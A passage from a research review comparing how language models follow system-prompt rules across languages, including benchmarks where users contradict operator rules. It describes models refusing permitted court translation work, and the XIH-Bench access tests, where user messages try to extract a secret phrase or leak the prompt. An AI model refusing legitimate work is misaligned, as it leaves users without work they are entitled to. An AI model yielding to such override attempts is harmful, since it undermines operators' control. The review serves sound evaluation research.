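Some rules caused trouble in all three languages. Models obeyed 79.6% of the constraints in the schedule tasks, and they often failed by adding an explanation to a reply that should have contained only the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models tested, got the meaning right in 92.5% of all its replies but obeyed 79.5% of the constraints. An operator who sees such failures in Spanish conversations should check whether they also occur in English before attributing them to the language.

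The instruction's language had a larger effect in *IFMTBench* (5.4 points for tasks with one constraint and 5.0 for tasks with several) than in MTM-Bench (3.2 points), but the results are compatible because the two effects were calculated differently. *IFMTBench* calculates the difference between each model's best and worst language, then averages those differences. MTM-Bench's figure is a difference between averages over 20 models, so if one model does best with Spanish instructions and another with Chinese ones, those differences partly cancel.

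MTM-Bench includes no low-resource languages, and Zhan and colleagues say their result may not extend beyond the three languages they tested. Models read Spanish and Chinese well, so a test in those languages can't show what happens when a model reads the user's language poorly.

### English prompts with replies in 22 other languages

Lower-resource languages do appear in MAXIFE, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which has the same 795 prompts in 23 languages. Each prompt joins an everyday request to between one and three instructions, 1,667 in all. Professional translators who were native speakers translated the instructions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the requests, and native speakers corrected them. With everything translated, the five models had these Loose Scores, which give credit for partial compliance:

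| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 82.5 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5 | 82.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1 | 76.6 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.9 | 72.3 | 65.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.2 | 58.7 | 31.5 |

Liu and colleagues ran the full cross-lingual version, with an English prompt and a reply in the target language, on two models only. The reply language stays the same, so any change in the score should come from how well the model read the prompt:

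| Resource level | GPT-3.5 Turbo, translated prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, English prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, translated prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (without English) | 68.0 | 68.6 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| Medium | 58.7 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 77.9 |
| Low | 31.5 | 52.7 | 65.8 | 74.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored higher with English prompts than with prompts in the reply language for all 16 medium- and low-resource languages. In Zulu, Gemini rose from 60.3 to 76.9, about a point below its score when both prompt and reply were in English. Apparently it could follow rules almost as well when writing Zulu as when writing English, and most of its difficulty was in reading the Zulu prompt. Averaged over the low-resource languages, English prompts closed about 70% of Gemini's gap to its all-English score and about 55% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The effect was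 small in high-resource languages and not always positive, with Gemini gaining 4 points in French and losing nearly 4 in Japanese.

These gains probably overstate what English rules would do for the bank, because the request is in English too. The bank's questions would still arrive in Zulu or Yoruba, so an English system prompt would remove only the risk of misreading the rule. Replies in the wrong language could also inflate the English-prompt scores, because a model asked for Zulu could answer in English and still pass a check on length or format.

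The choice of models adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues first tried English prompts on all five models with a small part of the data, then continued with the two that had relatively good results. They suggest that weaker models benefit more, which is plausible, since a model that already reads Zulu well has less to gain. But the published figures therefore come from the two weakest models in the study, picked after a trial in which the method had seemed to work. The comparison shows that trouble reading the prompt was once a large part of the problem in low-resource languages, but not how large a part it is today, because both models are now several generations old.

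A newer paper, *IndicIFEval*, suggests that the problem has not entirely gone away. Models did worse on its items that require an English reply when the prompt was in an Indian language than when it was in English. The drop was largest for Sanskrit prompts. Since the models write in English in both cases, the likely causes are misreading of the prompts and errors in their translation.

Liu and colleagues' detailed results also show that a rule can become easier or harder in another language without any change in the model's ability to follow it. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on two kinds of length rule, with fully translated prompts:

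| Rule | Swedish | Tamil | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a certain number of words | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Between two numbers of words | 98.5 | 12.1 | 38.7 |

Tamil and Zulu often express in one word what takes several in English. A reply with the same content therefore has fewer words, which keeps it under a maximum but can leave it short of a minimum. This is probably why the scores diverge sharply. The bank's 80-word limit would be easy to meet in Zulu, but it would also allow longer replies than the bank intended, and translating the rule without changing the number wouldn't prevent that.

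GPT-4o scored well on rules asking for a formal style, with 82.1 in Romanian, 92.1 in Tamil and 91.4 in Zulu. Its scores for a sarcastic tone fell from 99.3 in Romanian to 58.1 in Tamil and 49.0 in Zulu, although Liu and colleagues write that models do well on both style and tone across languages. A bank is more likely to want formality than sarcasm, so the scores for formal style are more useful to it.

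Some of the low scores seem to come from faults in the test. All five models scored zero in Tamil on two rules, one to write every sentence twice and one to make the first and last sentences identical. In Telugu, a related language, GPT-4o scored 48 and 71 on the same rules. It's hard to believe that no model could repeat a Tamil sentence, and a checking program that splits Tamil text incorrectly would explain the zeros.

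### Changing only the system prompt

MTM-Bench and MAXIFE change the language of a whole instruction. But an operator can translate only the system prompt and has no control over the language customers write in. Three studies change only the language of the system prompt.

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) comes closest to testing the operator's choice of system prompt language. It compares English system prompts with system prompts in the language of the question, for questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The 1,000 system prompts are random combinations of phrases such as "You are a mathematician" and "Write a humorous answer". Three small, downloadable models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) answered questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement.

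Accuracy was 50.3% with English system prompts and 51.0% with system prompts in the language of the question. English questions get the same prompt either way, so the difference for the other four languages is slightly larger, about 0.8 points if each language counts equally. English prompts also made accuracy vary slightly more between languages. The study calls the overall loss marginal.

These scores measure only whether the answer was correct. When a system prompt asked for humour, nobody checked whether the answer was funny, and a model could raise its score by ignoring the request and concentrating on the mathematics. An English system prompt did not make these small models much worse at answering French or Hindi questions, but the scores don't measure how often the models followed the prompt.

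In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) study unwanted refusals and warnings, which operators sometimes try to control with a rule. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries, and the models sometimes refuse or add warnings because its criminal cases describe violence and sexual offences. The researchers turned 100 passages from public rulings into 5,200 requests in German, French, Italian and English.

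Without a system prompt, how often some models refused to translate depended heavily on the output language. Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of translations into German. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused most often when translating into Italian (9.0%) and least often into English (4.4%), while Qwen3 32B never refused. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage rather than the output language multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A refusal rate of 5%, for example, would rise to about 8% for Llama and 12% for GPT-OSS.

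Wuhrmann and colleagues then gave Llama system prompts in all four languages. The shortest identified the model only as an assistant at the court. A second described the work, and a third added an explicit rule to reproduce disturbing material in full, without refusals or warnings. The short prompt halved the refusal rate. The explicit rule reduced refusals only moderately and had more effect on the warnings. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request.

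The evidence for that last finding, which favours translated prompts, is thin. It comes from one model and 500 requests, half of them chosen because Llama had already refused them or added a warning. The researchers ran each system prompt once, although their repeated runs had shown that chance accounts for about 27% of the variation in whether a model refuses or adds a warning. They published the effect of matching languages only as a graph and say it needs a larger analysis. The comparison also pools all mismatches, so for a German request, an Italian system prompt counts the same as an English one. Only the third prompt forbade refusals, so with the other two, a drop in refusals shows that the model was more willing to help, not that it obeyed a rule better.

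*Imperative Interference*, by Tony Mason, does measure obedience to a system prompt, but with translated prompts and users who write in English. Mason had a model translate the Claude Code prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish. He wrote 22 English messages, each designed to test one instruction in the prompt, and ran each three times. Average scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
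|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 69.3 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 78.8 |

Three of the four models did best with the English prompt, and Mistral did worst with it. Averaged across the models, scores were about the same for English (79.0) and Mandarin (78.8), and 3 to 4 points lower for Spanish and French. There were only 22 test messages, so a model's average changes by 4.5 points if it fully follows one instruction in one language and not at all in another. Haiku followed an instruction not to use a to-do tool in the step where a programmer saves changes when it was in English, but not when it was in Mandarin. This accounts for more than half of the gap between Haiku's English and Mandarin scores. Gemini followed the same instruction in Mandarin but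 not in English.

Some of the differences evidently come from the translation. One instruction tells the model to use a tool called Explore. The Spanish version turned the name into the verb "explorar", and Haiku's score on that test fell from 100% to 22%. Another instruction scored higher in Mandarin than in English, but the translator had put a key word in bold. No native speaker checked the translations. Mason also had the tested models judge some of their own replies, and the paper lists 7 such tests in one place and 18 in another.

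Mason explains the differences by arguing that commands such as "NEVER use X" carry a different social force in different languages, and that statements such as "X: disabled" would transfer better. When he rewrote one instruction as a list of statements, its scores varied 81% less between languages. Most of that effect came from Haiku, and Gemini did not improve at all. The rewritten version was also more explicit about what the model could and couldn't do, so clarity might explain the gain just as well as grammar. Mason also counts "Do X" among the statements that survive translation well, though it is a command. His advice to write rules as self-contained statements may be sound, but this experiment is weak evidence for his explanation.

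### Whether to translate the rule

For Spanish, French and Chinese, translating an English rule seems to make little difference when nobody contradicts the rule. Matching the languages raised obedience by about 2 points in MTM-Bench and accuracy by less than a point in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*. Liu and colleagues found differences in both directions. Careful translation may help slightly, but a bad translation can cancel effects this small, as the "Explore" example shows.

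For lower-resource languages, the available evidence favours writing rules in English, because a model that reads Zulu badly will misread a Zulu rule. The size of the advantage is unknown. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 9 points on average in low-resource languages when both the rule and the request were in English. The gain would probably be smaller with only the rule in English, and smaller still for a current model that reads those languages better.

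None of these studies measures how often replies to customers writing in a low-resource language obey a system prompt rule in English compared with the same rule in translation, which is the comparison the bank needs. Only *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* includes Hindi in a comparison of system prompts, and it scored the answers, not whether they followed the rules. Only MAXIFE includes Zulu, but it doesn't test customer messages in Zulu under an English rule. None of the studies includes Yoruba.

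## Experiments in which a user contradicts the operator's rule in another language

Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant, in Hindi, to ignore any length limit and write at least 300 words. The model may understand both this request and the bank's 80-word limit, which is written in English, but it can't obey both. Under the instruction hierarchy, it should follow the bank's limit, whatever language the customer uses.

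To test whether it does, Moon and colleagues published a benchmark called XIH-Bench in July 2026. They paired rules in six languages (English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese) with user contradictions in the same six languages, which makes 36 combinations. The rule and the contradiction share a language in six of these. The researchers ran the benchmark's 78,894 items on 13 models from five companies, ranging from GPT-5 to the very small Llama 3.2 3B.

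The items cover three rankings: the system prompt over the user, the system prompt over text that a tool returns, and the user over text that a tool returns. The bank's Hindi-speaking customer is an example of the system prompt over the user. Each ranking includes four kinds of conflict:

| Kind | The rule | The contradiction | How the test scores the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | For example, give exactly three bullet points | Give five numbered points | A program checks the format |
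| Task | Translate a passage into Korean | Answer a question about the passage | A program compares the reply with a Korean translation |
| Access | Say "Access Granted" only to someone who gives a secret code | A message designed to elicit the phrase without the code | A program looks for the phrase, the code or a leaked prompt |
| Persona | Introduce yourself as one professional | Introduce yourself as a different one | GPT-5-mini judges which persona the reply fits |

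A reply that obeys the user instead of the system prompt always counts against the model, which is debatable for some format conflicts. An operator who asked for three bullet points may not mind if a user prefers a numbered list of five. The task test is more lenient, since a reply can still pass if it translates the passage and then answers the question.

### The hierarchy compliance rate

The hierarchy compliance rate is a model's score when the user contradicts the system prompt divided by its score when the user doesn't. When the system prompt and the user's messages were both in English, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 96.1 over the four kinds of task without a contradiction and 26.5 with one, which gives a rate of 27.6%. When the contradiction was in Hindi, the scores were 96.5 and 46.5, which gives a rate of 48.2%.

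A rate of 100% means that the contradiction did not change the score. This matches the goal of Wallace and colleagues, who trained models to answer as if they had never seen an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

This comparison works less well for the access tests, because the two scores measure different abilities. The model only has to tell a correct code from an incorrect one when the user doesn't contradict the rule, but it has to resist an attack when the user does.

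### English rules and contradictions in other languages

These are the rates, in per cent, when the system prompt outranks the user, averaged over all 13 models:

| Language of the rule | English contradiction | German | Spanish | French | Hindi | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.9 | 49.9 | 47.6 | 49.3 | 52.4 | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| German | 47.6 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 46.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
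| Spanish | 43.0 | 43.8 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| French | 43.2 | 45.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 44.0 |
| Hindi | 41.0 | 42.6 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| Chinese | 45.4 | 49.3 | 46.8 | 47.1 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

On average, an English rule kept more of its score when the user contradicted it in another language than when the user contradicted it in English. The rate was 45.9% for English contradictions and higher for each of the other five languages, with the highest, 52.4%, for Hindi. A Hindi rule contradicted in English kept only 41.0%.

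Moon and colleagues explain the difference between these two figures by how strongly models respond to each language. A model that responds strongly to English instructions is more likely to follow a rule written in English, but also more likely to follow a user who contradicts a rule in English. Over all three rankings, English was the most effective language for the rule in 7 of the 13 models, and English contradictions were the hardest to override in 8. Hindi contradictions were usually among the easiest to override.

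A model's weakness in Hindi can only lower its score on the translated benchmarks, but it can help the operator when a customer contradicts a rule in Hindi, because the model is also less likely to follow the customer's instruction. For the bank, the worst of these arrangements would be a Hindi system prompt and a customer who contradicts it in English or French.

### Scores before and after the division

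An assistant can have a higher hierarchy compliance rate in one language and still break the rules more often in it. For example, the bank's assistant might obey the 80-word limit in 95% of English conversations when the customer doesn't contradict it and in 57% when the customer does, which gives a rate of 60% (57/95). In Yoruba, it might obey the limit in 70% and 49% of conversations, which gives a rate of 70% (49/70). The rate is 10 percentage points higher in Yoruba, but the assistant obeys the limit less often in both situations.

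The appendix to Moon and colleagues' paper gives the scores before the division, so readers can check whether this happened. The table shows averages over the 13 models when the system prompt outranks the user and any contradiction is in the user's language.

| User's language | English rule, no contradiction | English rule, contradiction | Translated rule, no contradiction | Translated rule, contradiction |
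|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.2 | 43.9 | | |
| German | 91.4 | 47.2 | 89.9 | 42.8 |
| Spanish | 91.1 | 44.8 | 90.1 | 38.9 |
| French | 91.4 | 46.4 | 89.0 | 39.1 |
| Hindi | 89.3 | 48.3 | 85.8 | 37.6 |
| Chinese | 89.9 | 44.2 | 88.9 | 42.4 |

Models obeyed an English rule more often when the user contradicted it in any of the five other languages than when the user contradicted it in English. Their scores were only 0.3 points higher for Chinese but 4.5 points higher for Hindi. The higher rates are therefore not a product of the division.

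The columns without a contradiction are also useful, because most customers don't try to override anything. When the rule is in English, the average score is 2.9 points lower for a Hindi-speaking user than for an English-speaking user, presumably because the model has to work on Hindi text. Llama 3.2 3B, which fell from 81.2 to 58.6, accounts for more than half of that difference. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same for both users.

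The table also gives some evidence that the bank should not translate its prompt for Hindi speakers, at least for rules like those in XIH-Bench. English rules did better than Hindi ones by 3.5 points when nobody contradicted them and by almost 11 points when the user did. They also did better than translated rules in the other four languages. These results support English prompts more strongly than the studies without conflicts do, although flaws in the translated rules could explain part of the advantage.

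Even so, the models usually failed to follow the rules when users contradicted them. No average in the table reaches 50 in these cases, so an operator using a typical model from this group could not rely on a format rule or a persona once a user objected to it, whatever the language.

### Differences between models

The averages combine models that behave very differently. This table gives hierarchy compliance rates, in per cent, for seven of them when the system prompt outranks the user. The last two columns are averages over the five languages other than English.

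| Model | English rule, English contradiction | English rule, contradiction in another language | Translated rule, contradiction in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.5 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6 | 43.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8 | 39.8 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 33.9 |
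| Qwen3 30B | 23.9 | 24.0 | 21.9 |

The choice of model matters far more than the choice of language. Rates averaged over all three rankings range from 21% for Qwen3 30B to 97% for GPT-5, while no two language combinations within a ranking differ by more than 16.3 points. The ranking also matters a lot for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about 90% of its score when a tool contradicted the user but only 29% when a user contradicted the system prompt.

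GPT-5 is the only model in this table that obeyed English rules less often when the contradiction was in another language. Moon and colleagues describe it as above 95% in every language, which is true of its averages over all three rankings, but it falls to 88.8% with a Chinese rule and a Spanish contradiction. With an English rule, its score before the division was 96.2 against an English contradiction and 89.6 against a Chinese one. GPT-5 also did slightly better with translated rules than with English ones in all five languages.

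If newer models resemble GPT-5, then the advantage of English rules is mostly limited to weaker models, and the bank might do slightly worse with Chinese-speaking customers who push back than with English-speaking ones. But GPT-5 is only one model, and each of its scores is based on about 400 items, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance. GPT-5-mini, from the same company, shows a clear difference in the opposite direction.

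Larger models don't reliably handle these conflicts better. The three GPT-5 models improve with size, but the three Llama models all stay near 50%, and Qwen3 30B does worse than Qwen3 4B. *IHEval* (2025), the English benchmark from which Moon and colleagues adapted their format and access tests, also found that conflict handling did not improve effectively with size.

Some models favour a language other than English. In Qwen3 30B, rules in Chinese kept 25% of their score, while rules in the other languages kept 20 to 21%. Mistral Small did best with German rules, at 41%, followed by Spanish rules at 38%. Moon and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, because Qwen models are especially strong in Chinese and the French company Mistral AI emphasises European languages. They also argue that contradictions in a model's favoured language are unusually hard to override, and warn that an attacker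 could exploit this.

The evidence for that warning is weak. In Qwen3 30B, Chinese contradictions seem hard to override only because the average for the other languages includes Hindi, in which contradictions are very easy to override. Without Hindi, Chinese is about average. The same is true of German, Spanish and French in Mistral Small. The results for Mistral's two smaller models are also hard to explain by specialisation, because both models did best with Chinese rules and worst with Spanish ones.

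### When the rule and the contradiction are in different languages

Averaged over all three rankings, the hierarchy compliance rate was 3.0 points higher when the two instructions were in different languages than when they were in the same one. Moon and colleagues call this the Language Boundary Effect. It appears in 12 of the 13 models, apparently all but GPT-5, and in all 15 language pairs, where it ranges from 2.2 to 4.0 points.

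Most of the effect comes from conflicts between users and tools, where the gain is 6.2 points. The gain is only 1.6 points when the system prompt conflicts with the user, and it appears in 9 of the 13 models, so operators can expect little protection from a difference in language alone. English rules gained more against other languages, about 3.3 points on average, because models also respond strongly to English.

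To check that the overall effect doesn't merely reflect which languages or models do well, Moon and colleagues compared each item with its version without a contradiction, adjusting for language, model, ranking and kind of conflict. They excluded the access tests. The contradiction lowered scores by 2.4 points less when it was in a different language from the rule. This difference was 4.1 points for format conflicts and 3.1 for task conflicts, but there was none for persona conflicts. The difference was largest for Mistral's models, at 4.8 points, and indistinguishable from zero for OpenAI's.

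The kind of conflict also affects whose language matters. Moon and colleagues broke the results down for six of the models, over all three rankings. The figures are average compliance rates, in per cent, for the languages with the lowest and highest rates:

| Kind | When the rule's language changes | When the contradiction's language changes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 67.9 (Hindi) to 72.5 (English) | 66.3 (English) to 77.0 (Hindi) |
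| Task | 43.8 (Hindi) to 50.5 (English) | 42.1 (English) to 49.9 (Hindi) |
| Access | 45.5 (French) to 54.0 (Hindi) | 45.2 (Chinese) to 50.6 (Hindi) |
| Persona | 64.7 (Chinese) to 74.2 (English) | 66.9 (German) to 72.0 (Chinese) |

The bank's 80-word limit is most like a format rule, so how reliably the model follows it probably depends more on the customer's language than on the language of the prompt. For a persona instruction such as "you are a friendly adviser at a bank", the language of the prompt matters more. English is the best language for three of the four kinds of rule, and Hindi is best for access rules.

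None of the four kinds closely matches the ban on investment advice. A customer who asks which fund to buy may never mention the rule or give an instruction that opposes it, so the model has to recognise that the rule forbids the request itself. Because the contradictions in XIH-Bench are usually explicit, the benchmark provides little evidence about how well models notice a forbidden request in Hindi.

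### Why a difference in language might help

Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps a model keep the two instructions apart. Earlier research found that multilingual models process different languages in partly separate ways. If an English rule and a Hindi contradiction are more distinct inside the model, it may also be easier for the model to track which came from the operator. Other researchers have made models follow the hierarchy more reliably by marking the source of each piece of text in the input, which is consistent with this explanation.

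Moon and colleagues present source separation as a hypothesis, since they didn't examine what happens inside the models. It can explain why the effect is largest in the models that follow the hierarchy poorly and absent in GPT-5, which may not need the extra cue. It doesn't explain why a change of language makes no difference to persona conflicts.

A preference for certain languages, regardless of source, could explain some of the other results. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested something similar with facts instead of instructions. They hid two contradictory statements in different languages in a collection of news articles, such as two different names for a band's original singer. They then swapped the languages and asked the same question again. If a model changed its answer to follow the language, they counted this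 as a sign of language bias.

One study gave 12 models two statements in different languages that conflicted over a name, using English, German, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Nearly all the answers gave one name without mentioning the other. Most of the models ignored Russian statements more often than chance would predict, and several preferred Chinese. Models also tended to favour statements in the language of the question. Neither statement outranked the other, so these preferences did not come from a hierarchy. A similar preference for English instructions would produce much of what Moon and colleagues found, namely that English rules are strong and English contradictions are hard to override.

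Placing both instructions in the same message can help separate the two explanations. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used this control in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which did not vary the language of the instructions. They gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as replying in JSON (a data format) and replying in plain prose. In one condition, the system prompt contained one demand and the user's message contained the other. In the control, the user's message contained both.

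The models followed the system prompt in between 10% and 96% of the conflicts. Compared with the control, three models gave an instruction more weight when it was in the system prompt, two gave it about the same weight, and three gave it less. Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the models in XIH-Bench, had the lowest score and was one of the three that gave system prompts less weight. If such a model follows the operator's rule more often when the user contradicts it in Hindi, the reason may be that a Hindi instruction affects the model less than an English one, not that the model gives the operator priority.

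XIH-Bench has no such control. If researchers put an English and a Hindi instruction in the same user message and models still followed the English one more often, that would suggest a preference for English. Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal activity just before it began to reply, and predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of wording reached 80%. If the source separation explanation is right, the operator's and user's instructions should be easier to distinguish with similar methods when they are in different languages.

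### Limits of the test

XIH-Bench includes no low-resource languages, and Hindi is the least well-resourced of its six. Moon and colleagues chose languages that the models' developers support (with Chinese as a partial exception), so that a failure would reflect the conflict and not a lack of basic ability in the language. That makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the bank's Yoruba-speaking customers. A contradiction in Yoruba might sway the model even less than one in Hindi, or the model might misunderstand the whole message, and the results aren't enough to predict which.

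Most of the conversations are also short, with a rule, a task and a single contradiction. A real customer could repeat a request, rephrase it or switch to English when a Hindi request fails. Switching might work, since most of the models have more trouble overriding contradictions in English, but XIH-Bench doesn't test switching.

Translation could explain part of the results. GPT-5.2 translated everything except the passages for the task conflicts, which already existed in all six languages. People then reviewed the translations and corrected systematic errors. *IHEval* found that the strictness of an instruction's wording easily changes how models handle a conflict. Moon and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to keep the original strictness, but if the Hindi versions came out slightly softer, models would follow Hindi instructions less often, both as the operator's rule and as the user's contradiction.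 Moon and colleagues found this pattern for format and task conflicts.

The access tests don't fully separate the languages, because the phrase "Access Granted" stays in English in every version. A Hindi attack therefore shares some English text with the English attack. This may partly explain why the language of the contradiction matters less there than in the format tests.

No other group seems to have repeated the experiment or extended it to more languages. GPT-5's result most needs a second test, because it determines whether operators who use strong models can expect rules written in English to hold better or worse when the user writes in another language. That test would need many more items per language pair, since GPT-5 disobeys so rarely that the result depends on a few dozen failures.

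## Rules about which language to answer in

None of the bank's three rules mentions language. Suppose the bank adds a fourth, either "reply in the customer's language" or, because its compliance staff read only English, "always reply in English". If a customer writes in Hindi, the first version requires a reply in Hindi and the second becomes harder to follow, while the 80-word limit stays the same. In MTM-Bench, the reply language was the main source of loss even though every task stated which language to use.

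A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each using probabilities that depend on the system prompt, the customer's messages and the reply so far. In training text, a Hindi sentence is usually followed by another Hindi sentence, so a conversation in Hindi makes Hindi words more likely. A one-line rule requiring English has to outweigh that effect. Once a reply has begun in Hindi, its first words make more Hindi likely.

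*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) measured these probabilities in Qwen3 8B, a small model, using text chosen to make it slip into the wrong language. When the likely next tokens included one in a different language from the previous token, that token ranked first 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. The model therefore usually had a suitable token available but gave it too little weight.

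### Language confusion

Researchers call output in an unintended language "language confusion", a term from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). The term covers whole replies in the wrong language, a few wrong lines, or single stray words. The paper's benchmark has 15 languages and two settings. In one, the user writes in a language and expects a reply in the same language. In the other, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language. The table gives the percentage of replies in which every line was in the right language.

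| Model | Reply in the prompt's language | English prompt, reply in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 |

Llama 3 answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean, while Llama 3.1 answered all of them in Korean, so a developer can evidently fix the problem between versions, at least when the model only has to answer in the prompt's language. Every model did worse when asked to answer in a different language from the prompt's. The prompts themselves may explain part of that drop, since only this second test included a set of long, complex ones. Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes Command R+. They stopped replies at 100 tokens, so they would have missed any later change of language.

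More recent results suggest that language confusion is now rare when a conversation stays in one widely used language. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested the same version of Command R+ and four newer models in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Each model replied in the language of the conversation at least 98% of the time when that language stayed the same, but failures appeared when the user changed language.

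### When the user switches language

Kim and colleagues took 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns and translated them into the other four languages. They then changed the language of the user's last message only and checked whether the reply matched it. For three of the models, they repeated the test with a system prompt that said "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message". These are the percentages of replies that matched:

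| Model | Switch from English | Switch to English | Switch to English, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

All five models usually followed a switch away from English, although DeepSeek's rate fell to 73.1% for switches into Chinese. When the user switched back to English, GPT-5 nearly always followed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always stayed in the other language.

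The amount of text in each language can explain only part of this. It is consistent with Gemini's results, since Gemini followed 82.4% of switches to English in the shortest conversations and 60.9% in the longest. But Claude followed 96% of switches away from English and only 8% of switches back to it, even though the amount of earlier text was the same in both cases. Claude also followed switches between two other languages more often than switches to English, at rates from 19% (Arabic to Spanish) to 81% (Spanish to Arabic). This pattern might be a side effect of training a model not to fall back on English, but the study doesn't test that. Kim and colleagues suggest that some developers train for consistency within a conversation and others for responsiveness to the latest message.

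When a user sends one English message in a German conversation, a model with no language rule can reasonably keep answering in German, because the user may have switched by accident. Claude Opus 4.5, however, failed to switch in about 93% of cases even when the system prompt told it to. Few results on system prompt rules are so one-sided for such a capable model, but this one comes from a single one-sentence instruction and conversations that the researchers prepared in advance. GPT-5's score is little evidence that it follows such rules, because it switched languages even without the instruction.

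Models seem to keep following other rules when the user switches languages. 69 of the conversations tested whether the model still followed an instruction from the first turn, such as a limit of four words per item, and the other 113 tested whether it remembered what the user had said. Over both types, Claude's accuracy was 54.4% in English conversations, 48.5% in conversations wholly in another language, and 48.9% or 49.9% when the language changed at the end. The switch itself apparently didn't lower accuracy beyond the usual loss outside English. GPT-5 scored 52.5% after a switch to English and 57.1% in all-English conversations, but accuracy varied by up to 3 points between repeated runs.

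Real users switch languages mid-conversation. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 students at universities in Curaçao and Aruba chat with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick about their studies and then about local food and culture. Many people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba), a low-resource creole. The system prompt told the model to reply entirely in the language of the latest message. Depending on the topic and the model, between 28% and 67% of students changed language at least once in a five-minute chat. A model that settled on a language at the start would have replied in the wrong language in many of these conversations, and Bush and colleagues advise against that design.

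The models sometimes broke the rule. One student wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish, and answered in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Another wrote two words of Dutch, got a reply in a mixture of Papiamentu and Dutch, and switched to English to say that they hadn't understood the question. Only a small share of the students' own language switches followed such mismatches, but that doesn't show how often the models broke the rule, because a student may ignore a mismatch.

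### Instructions compared with changes inside the model

"Always reply in English" is a different test, because every message a customer writes in Hindi pushes the model toward replying in Hindi. The closest evidence comes from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which compares instructions with steering, a way of changing a model's internal activity while it writes. The most successful steering method takes the model's average activity on text in the desired language, subtracts its average on text in the original language, and adds the difference to the model's activity at one layer.

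The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and models must answer each question in all 32. To tell the model which language to use, the researchers added a sentence such as "Respond in German" to the question. They scored each method on *F*, the share of answers in the right language, and *R*, the relevance of the answers as rated by another model. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*), which stays low if either *F* or *R* is low. A method with 50% of answers in the right language and 90% relevance scores 64, compared with an arithmetic mean of 70.

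Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.7 with English instructions and 84.5 with steering. Nearly all of the difference came from how often it answered in the right language, which was 54.8% of the time with instructions and 83.5% with steering. Instructions did worst when the desired language was English, with only 3.7% of answers in English. Questions already in English make up 3.1% of the cases, so "Respond in English" seems to have had almost no effect on the rest. In one example, a user asks in Russian how to develop critical thinking, and the model answers in Russian despite the instruction. With steering and no instruction, it answers in English.

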